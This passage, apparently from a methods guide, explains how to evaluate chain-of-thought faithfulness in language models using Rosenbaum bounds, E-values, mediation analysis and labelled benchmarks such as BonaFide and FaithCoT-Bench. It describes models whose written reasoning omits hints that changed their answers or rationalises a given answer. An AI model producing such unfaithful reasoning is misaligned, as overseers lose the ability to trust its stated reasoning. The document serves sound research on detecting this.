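For large sets of specifications, researchers estimate the indices from a sample. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a common design needs $N(p+2)$ runs, where $p$ is the number of choices and $N$ is the size of the basic sample. With five choices and $N = 1{,}000$, that is 7,000 runs, so the design makes no sense for a set of 56 specifications. It becomes useful when a set has many thousands of specifications or includes a continuous setting such as temperature.

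### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The term "sensitivity analysis" has other meanings. Short and colleagues note that some researchers use it as a synonym for multiverse analysis. In epidemiology, it often means working out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result.

Suppose a researcher has a model's finished chains but can't edit them, and wants to know whether writing a checking step makes the answer more likely to be right. She forms 150 pairs of chains, each pair from the same question, one with a check and one without. Both answers are right in 45 pairs and wrong in another 45. In the remaining 60 pairs, only one answer is right, and in 45 of those it comes from the chain with the check. So chains with a check are right 60% of the time, and chains without one are right 40% of the time.

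If checks appeared at random, a split of 45 to 15 would be very unlikely (p < .001). But nobody assigned the checks, so a chain that sets up the problem well may be more likely both to include a check and to end in the right answer, even if the check does nothing. Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this an unmeasured confounder.

Rosenbaum bounds measure how much of this the result could withstand. The researcher assumes that two chains that look alike in her data could differ in their odds of containing a check by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ (gamma). At $\Gamma = 1$, checks are as good as random. For larger values, she assumes the worst case, in which the hidden cause always favours the chain that turned out right. In each of the 60 split pairs, the right chain then has the check with probability

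$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

At $\Gamma = 1.5$ this probability is 60%, and the chance of getting at least 45 out of 60 is about .01. At $\Gamma = 2$ it is 67%, and the chance is about .11. The result stops being significant at about $\Gamma = 1.8$, which *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls the sensitivity value. So a hidden cause that nearly doubles the odds of a check could explain the result, provided it also strongly predicts which answers are right. By comparison, the link between smoking and cancer holds up at large values of $\Gamma$, according to *Beyond Standard Errors, Part I*.

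### The E-value

The E-value summarises a similar question in one number and doesn't require matched pairs. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start from the risk ratio (RR), which is how many times as likely an outcome is in one group as in another. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain away the result:

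$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

Their main example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) ≈ 7.26. The study hadn't controlled for smoking. To account for the whole difference, smoking would have to be 7.26 times as common among mothers who used formula and also multiply the risk of death by 7.26. If one of those associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

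The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a hidden cause can produce. If its risk ratios with the supposed cause and the outcome are $a$ and $b$, it can inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

$$B = \frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and quadrupled the risk of death, $B$ would be 8/5 = 1.6, and the risk ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6 ≈ 2.4. The E-value is the value of $a$ and $b$, when the two are equal, at which $B$ reaches the observed risk ratio.

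For the checking steps, the risk ratio is 60/40 = 1.5 and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.4. A good start to a chain could plausibly be associated that strongly with both checks and right answers, so the result would be weak evidence that checking helps.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. In the infant study, that end is 1.8, and its E-value is 3.0. They caution that the same E-value is stronger evidence of an effect in a study that has already controlled for the obvious causes. A low E-value also doesn't show that there is no effect.

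VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) acknowledge in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* that researchers can misuse the E-value. But ignoring unmeasured confounding is common too. They cite a review of 69 papers that didn't report E-values, 52 of which apparently didn't discuss it at all.

### Why edits don't need an E-value

A researcher who edits the reasoning decides which chains receive a mistake. In the example with 56 specifications, every chain gets both the edit and its control, so the questions are equally difficult on both sides of the comparison. No hidden cause can bias the average effect of the edit, so an E-value, which addresses that kind of bias, is unnecessary. An E-value also wouldn't help with strange text or a badly matched control, because the experimenter introduces those problems.

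A researcher can still reintroduce confounding by discarding responses without a usable answer, because the remaining edited chains may come from easier questions than the remaining controls. Keeping a question only if both its edited and control responses are usable ensures that the two groups cover the same questions, but the result then applies only to those questions.

### Separating the path through the text from the direct path

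Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between, called the mediator. For language models, the prompt is the cause, the chain of thought is the mediator and the answer is the outcome. Zaman and Srivastava used it to measure how hints affect answers through chains of thought that never mention them.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, had earlier applied it to whole questions. They had GPT-4 write an altered version of each question and filtered out bad versions by hand. In one example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" A model then wrote reasoning for both versions.

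To measure the effect through the text, they kept the question about Vulcan but gave the model the reasoning about Neptune, and recorded how far accuracy fell. For the direct effect, they kept the reasoning about Vulcan and changed the question. They did this on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which need several facts, on school maths problems and on questions about cause and effect. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, with the effect through the text first and the direct effect second:

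| Model answering | Who wrote the reasoning | StrategyQA | School maths | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 | 29.1 / 48.0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 | 21.1 / 27.4 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 | 4.6 / 10.8 |

On StrategyQA, the conclusion depends on whose reasoning ChatGPT reads. The effect through the reasoning text is larger than the direct effect when ChatGPT reads its own reasoning, but smaller when it reads GPT-4's. Paul and colleagues call the effects measured with GPT-4's reasoning "controlled", and *CASE* still uses that version as a measure of faithfulness.

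One explanation for GPT-4's low figure for maths is that, when given the wrong reasoning, it often treated the steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones.

Although Paul and colleagues' swaps are experimental, their comparison of shorter and longer maths problems is observational, because they didn't assign the number of steps. For LLaMA-3-70B, the effect through the text fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step ones, and they concluded that longer reasoning is less faithful. But problems with more steps are usually harder, and the effect is a fall in accuracy, so it can't exceed the model's starting accuracy. If the model solves only 40% of the six-step problems, for example, the effect can't exceed 40 points, however much the model relies on its reasoning.

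### The two paths may not add up

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is true only if the researcher measures one of them with the hint in the prompt and the other without it.

In the train example from the first section, the probability of the hinted answer is 0.05 with the plain question and plain chain, 0.70 if only the chain changes, and 0.10 if only the question changes. Suppose it is 0.90 when both change. The total effect is then 0.85, but the effect through the text (0.65) and the direct effect (0.05) add up to 0.70. The remaining 0.15 is an interaction. The hint makes the model more likely to follow the faulty arithmetic, or the arithmetic makes it more likely to follow the hint.

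When the hint is already in the prompt, changing the chain of thought raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, so the effect through the text is 0.80 instead of 0.65. Both figures are correct, so a researcher should say which one she is reporting and ideally publish all four probabilities.

### The assumptions mediation needs

In studies of people, the main difficulty is that researchers can't assign the mediator. A trial can randomly assign a drug that lowers blood pressure, but not the blood pressure each patient ends up with. Diet might affect both blood pressure and heart attacks, and so distort the estimate of how much of the drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. *Sensitivity Analysis in Nonrandomized Longitudinal Mediation Analysis* calls the assumption that no such shared cause exists critical but untestable.

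A researcher who only compares the chains of thought a model happened to write needs to assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the chain and the answer. She can use an E-value or a similar method to see how much a violation of this assumption would matter. With an open-weight model, she can avoid the assumption by pasting any chain after any question.

Pasting instead assumes that the model responds to the pasted chain as it would to its own, which is doubtful when a question about Neptune comes with reasoning about Vulcan. The mismatch is smaller in Zaman and Srivastava's combinations because the chains don't mention the hint that is missing from the question.

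The researcher also has to decide what counts as the mediator. When a model writes a chain after reading a hint, its internal values at each word of the chain can carry information about the hint that isn't in the text. Pasting the same words after the plain question makes the model recalculate those values without the hint, so the analysis counts any influence the original values carried as direct. *CASE* instead counts it as influence that passes through the chain. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures the internal route by replacing the values at the chain's words and comparing the loss of performance with the loss from matched control replacements. A study of the text and a study of the internal values could therefore reach different results and both be correct.

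Selecting questions can also bias the split between the paths. If a researcher keeps only the questions where a hint changed the answer, as hint tests usually do, she keeps chains that happened to end in the hinted answer. Those chains will tend to favour that answer wherever she pastes them, so the effect through the text will be larger than over all the questions.

The result also depends on the outcome measure. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted option, and separately how much it lowered the combined probability of the other options. The hint's effect through the text exceeded its direct effect more often on the second measure. The two measures would be equal if the options always held all the probability, so some probability must have moved to or from words that aren't options. A researcher who recorded only the hinted option's probability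 would miss this shift.

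## Checking the tests on cases where the right answer is known

A specification curve can show that a result is robust, meaning that it stays about the same across reasonable versions of a test. It can't show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures the property the researcher cares about, because versions that share a flaw will give similar results.

Suppose a researcher runs 32 versions of the mistake test on questions about train times, and every estimate of $\Delta$ falls between 17 and 21 points. The second model, which writes the mistakes, also leaves a stray line break after each one. The model under test treats the break as the end of the reasoning and guesses the answer. The controls have no line break, so all 32 versions measure the effect of the break. Shuffling the labels would give a tiny p-value, because the break does change the model's answers.

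She could catch the problem by testing chains where she already knows what should happen. Some chains might include a remark irrelevant to the arrival time, such as "it is raining in Leeds", and changing "raining" to "snowing" shouldn't change the answer. If the 32 versions still give about 19 points, something other than the content of the reasoning is changing the answers.

A significant result doesn't show that a test is valid. Every measure that Jia and colleagues checked against hint acknowledgement differed significantly between their two models, including the one that ranked the models in the opposite order. To check validity, researchers need cases labelled for the property the test is supposed to measure.

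### Steps that must have happened

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark of 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. The labels come from tasks where the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken.

Suppose a prompt assigns 50 people to 50 rooms and gives each room a random door code. Asked for the code to Ana's room, the model answers QX41, which belongs to room 7. It is unlikely to have produced that code without connecting Ana to room 7, since a guess would be right only 2% of the time. That step of the chain is therefore faithful if it puts Ana in room 7, but not if it puts her in room 3 before giving QX41. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network or judging how convincing the chain sounds.

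Researchers often score a test against labels like these using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen faithful chain a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three faithful chains score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and two unfaithful ones score 0.1 and 0.4. The test scores the faithful chain higher in five of the six possible pairs, so its AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the test tends to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones.

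Most metrics were near chance on BonaFide. The best metric for whole chains scored 0.70, and a different metric was best for individual steps but scored only 0.59. A specification curve built from metrics near chance would provide little evidence about faithfulness, even if all its estimates agreed.

This result is strong evidence against using edits to decide whether a chain is a true account of the model's reasoning, but weaker evidence against using them to measure causal dependence. In the room example, a model might truthfully write "room 7" and still answer QX41 after someone deletes the sentence, because it can look up the room again. A truncation test would correctly show no dependence on the sentence, and BonaFide's label of "faithful" for the step would also be correct.

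### Labels from expert readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used labels from two experts on language models, who read more than 1,000 chains from four models, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. They labelled each chain separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, then checked each other's labels and discarded any chains they still disagreed on. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured after the discussions, so it doesn't show how often two experts would agree independently.

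Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods with these labels, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags), and 100 is perfect. Averaging their scores over the 16 combinations of model and subject gives:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
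| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Truncation | 41 |
| Inserting mistakes | 45 |
| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 62 |

The edit-based tests beat random guessing, but only the mistake test has an average F1 clearly above that of a rule that flags every chain as unfaithful. In the released data, the experts labelled 340 of 1,304 chains unfaithful, so that rule would have a precision of 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 41. The mistake test's scores of 67 and 59 on algebra for the two open models raise its average. Shen and colleagues suggest that edits work better in algebra because each step depends closely on the one before.

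Experts probably cannot tell by reading a chain of reasoning whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against rating faithfulness this way, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, so they use visible signs of unfaithfulness as a substitute. The most common sign was a skipped step, but a model that skips a step in writing may have skipped it internally too, which would make the chain faithful.

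One of their published examples shows how subjective the labels can be. The question is what "coma" originally stood for, and one option is "Cessation Of Motor Activity". The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes, correctly, that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". But a Greek origin is a good reason to think a word isn't an acronym, so it is hard to see what reasoning the model overturned.

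The language model judges' high scores are also limited evidence that they can detect what happened inside the model. The paper's prompt for a judge uses the same three labels as the experts' instructions, with similar definitions. A judge that reads the same text as the experts could therefore agree with them even if neither detected what happened inside the model.

### When wrong answers predict the labels

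Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that one could predict the experts' labels fairly well without reading the reasoning. In the released data, 233 of the 340 chains in the two unfaithful categories (69%) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). Suppose a "test" simply calls every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful. For a random pair of chains, one unfaithful and one faithful, the test ranks them correctly if only the unfaithful one is wrong, and ties if both are wrong or both are right:

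$$0.69 \times 0.71 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.69 \times 0.29 + 0.31 \times 0.71) \approx 0.70$$

On the 633 chains with all the necessary data, this rule scored 0.696, and no edit-based or structural measure scored higher. A language model judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.782 on the full set. Bentham and colleagues had raised a similar worry about scores for whole models, which tracked the models' accuracy.

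The exact figure depends on the version of the data. In Shen and colleagues' paper, 204 of the 389 unfaithful chains (52%) had wrong answers, and the same calculation then gives 0.64. The experts probably knew which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. This may have led the experts to look harder for faults in the reasoning given for those answers, so some of the association could come from the labelling.

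The most striking result concerns step removal. This measure deletes one step at a time and averages how much the probability of the answer changes, with a larger change taken as a sign of faithfulness. Its AUROC was 0.349, so it pointed the wrong way. Its average scores were:

| | Experts said faithful | Experts said unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

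Chains that were both correct and faithful scored lowest. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a deleted step again more easily than one that made up a justification for its answer. They conclude that the measure tracks how tightly the answer is coupled to the text. That is close to causal dependence, so researchers who want to measure causal dependence can still use step removal, as long as they don't call a high score faithful.

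The same reversal appeared in chains that didn't mention a hint, even though the hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right. Step removal scored 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These labels don't depend on human readers, but the chains labeled faithful all came from problems the model had solved without a hint. The model would probably cope well with missing steps on those problems, so this is weak independent evidence that the measure is reversed.

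### Planting a belief in the model

A researcher can also create a case by controlling what the model believes, instead of labelling finished chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two versions of a model, one told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

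They gave one version of the model both explanations and checked whether each test scored the faithful one higher. The share of pairs a test ranks correctly is its diagnosticity, a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). As with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance. These are the results for three tasks, averaged over Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Questions needing several facts |
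|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Truncation | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mistake | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The table leaves out a fourth task, on analogies between capital cities, because planting the beliefs often failed there. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two explanations. The supposedly faithful explanation should be more probable, but on the analogies it was the more probable one less than half the time. They call the results for this task unreliable.

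Checking the tests evidently involves specification choices too, because Zaman and Srivastava's rankings depended on how they scored the tests. In their first draft, from February 2025, they found paraphrasing the most reliable test. The filler test's score on the fact-checking task with Gemma rose from 0.280 in that draft to 0.893 in the published version. In the published version, they count ties as half and warn that results change significantly depending on whether a test uses the signed or the unsigned change in probability. If an answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80 when filler replaces the explanation, the answer's measured dependence on the explanation is 0.20 using the unsigned change and −0.20 using the signed change. They don't report how much each choice contributed to the new ranking.

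The filler test has an advantage in this design. Write $u$ for the faithful explanation, $v$ for the unfaithful one and $p$ for the probability of the model's answer. If the same dots replace both explanations, the difference between their scores is

$$[\,p(u) - p(\text{dots})\,] - [\,p(v) - p(\text{dots})\,] = p(u) - p(v)$$

The dots cancel out, so the test only compares how probable each explanation makes the answer, and an explanation that contradicts the planted belief will often make it less probable. In the main results, longer explanations got more dots, so the dots cancelled out only approximately. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced every explanation with a single short row of dots, the test became more accurate on every task except counting, where it stayed about the same.

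### Why the benchmarks disagree

BonaFide suggests that most tests barely work, while *A Causal Lens* ranks filler first and truncation second among the tests of reasoning. Part of the difference probably comes from what each benchmark compares. *A Causal Lens* compares two explanations of the same answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. BonaFide's AUROC also compares chains from different questions, so differences in difficulty can affect the score.

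Suppose a test scores the faithful explanation 0.02 higher than the unfaithful one on every question, but scores vary much more than that between questions. The test ranks every pair from the same question correctly, so its diagnosticity is 1. AUROC compares every faithful explanation with every unfaithful one, which makes 100 pairs for ten questions. The test ranks the 10 pairs from the same question correctly and half of the other 90, for an AUROC of 0.55. A test can therefore be good at comparing two explanations of the same answer but almost useless for deciding which of many chains to trust.

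The texts also differ. Zaman and Srivastava wrote short explanations that state the planted belief directly, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention it. BonaFide's chains come from models solving tasks, so an unfaithful step may be one of many and doesn't have to contradict anything in the prompt. Scores in *A Causal Lens* already fall as the reasoning gets more complicated. Truncation's score drops from 0.80 on simple facts to about chance on questions that need several facts.

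BonaFide is the more relevant benchmark for studying whether the chains a model writes are true accounts of its reasoning. *A Causal Lens* is better evidence about whether a test responds to the content of an explanation when everything else stays the same.

### Calibrating the 56 specifications

A researcher can use labelled cases to decide which versions of a test to trust before she runs them on the model she cares about. The labels have to match what she wants to estimate. For causal dependence, she needs reasoning chains where she knows whether the answer depends on the text, and none of the three benchmarks was designed to provide such chains.

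*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which the model produces a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule calculates the decision from it. In an invented example, a model fills in a checklist for a grant application, and the number of ticks determines which of five grades the application gets. The model ticks four boxes and gives a B. If the researcher then removes a tick, the correct grade under the rule becomes a C. The paper's strict score counts a case as faithful only if the model's decision matches the rule both before and after the edit.

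This check still relies on an edit, so it can share flaws with the tests it is meant to check. Strange text may change the grade, but it is less likely to change it to the one the rule predicts. This safeguard is much weaker when there are only two possible decisions, because any change is then the predicted one.

Suppose she collects 100 chains whose answers follow the rule after repeated edits, and another 100 where she has edited only an irrelevant remark. She runs the specifications on both groups and gets these results, which are invented for illustration. The last column repeats the medians from the earlier example with 56 specifications.

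| Versions | AUROC on labelled chains | $\Delta$ where it should be zero | Median $\Delta$ on the model of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.74 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Truncation | 0.66 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Mistake, later text rewritten | 0.54 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Mistake, immediate answer | 0.71 | 9 | 21.5 |

With 100 chains of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.04, so 0.54 is consistent with guessing. The model may be correcting the mistakes. She could reasonably drop these 16 versions, but that would raise the median of her curve for corrupted reasoning from 15 to 21.5 points. She therefore has to set the rule for dropping versions before she sees any results from the model of interest.

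The versions that ask for an immediate answer rank the chains well, but they show 9 points of dependence where there should be none. An AUROC can't reveal this error because it depends only on the ranking, which stays the same if every score rises by 9 points or doubles. The researcher should look for the cause, such as a badly matched control. If she just subtracted 9 from 21.5, she would be assuming the error is the same size on the new model.

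She could also keep a weak version but give it less weight, for example in proportion to how far its AUROC exceeds 0.5. The weight for removing the reasoning would then be split 60% to filler and 40% to truncation, giving a combined estimate of 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 5.3 points. But the AUROC doesn't justify those exact weights, and the combined figure hides the gap between the two edits. Dropping the versions that fail and reporting the others separately is easier to defend.

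Some useless versions will pass by luck. If all 56 were useless and she required an AUROC two standard errors above chance, one or two would probably pass. She could catch most of these by selecting versions on half the labelled chains and checking them on the other half.

Calibration can also show that a seemingly harmless choice matters. The example treated a changed answer and a fall in probability as equivalent outcome measures because their averages were similar. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, Zaman and Srivastava's filler test scored 0.828 when it used the fall in probability and 0.500 when it used only whether the answer changed. A yes-or-no outcome produces many ties, so it may compare individual chains poorly even if its average over many questions is fine.

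The labels need checking as well. FaithCoT-Bench has four codes that combine faithfulness with correctness, and its documentation originally reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues worked out the correct meanings by comparing the stored answers with the answer key. Anyone who relied on the documentation before it was corrected in July 2026 would have swapped the two groups.

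### Validity may not carry over

A test that passes on labelled chains can still fail on a new task. Angdembay and colleagues found this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They told models to justify a given answer, and trained probes to distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions. The probes worked on all seven models, but they did no better than chance on the chains that experts had labelled, in the two models where this could be tested.

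Probes trained on chains with unmentioned hints did somewhat better, but the results depended on the source of the chains. For Llama, probes trained on maths problems worked on the unfaithful wrong answers that experts had found, but probes trained on logic puzzles didn't. For Qwen it was the other way round. The constructed cases that were easiest to detect were the poorest guide to the cases experts had found.

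Researchers also tend to apply results from one benchmark more widely than the evidence supports. *CASE* uses filler and truncation as its main edit-based measures of faithfulness, citing *A Causal Lens* for their reliability. But *CASE* cuts each chain after every sentence and calculates an area over the curve, whereas the main results in *A Causal Lens* come from keeping the first third of a short explanation. These are different specifications of the truncation test, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

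A researcher can measure part of this risk by leaving out one task at a time. With labelled chains from five tasks, she chooses her specifications on four and checks them on the fifth, repeating this for each task in turn. If versions that pass on four tasks regularly fail on the task left out, she has little reason to trust them on a sixth. The labelled chains should also be similar in length and difficulty to the ones she wants to study, and ideally come from the same model. Most of the labelled chains in FaithCoT-Bench and all the explanations in *A Causal Lens* are much shorter than the hundreds of sentences a reasoning model may write.

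Researchers can label only the cases where the task or the experimenter reveals what happened, so even the test that best matches those labels remains unchecked on other cases. Sun and colleagues point out that when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning, there is no gold standard and every existing metric is a proxy. Those are also the cases where people most want to know whether they can rely on the stated reasoning.
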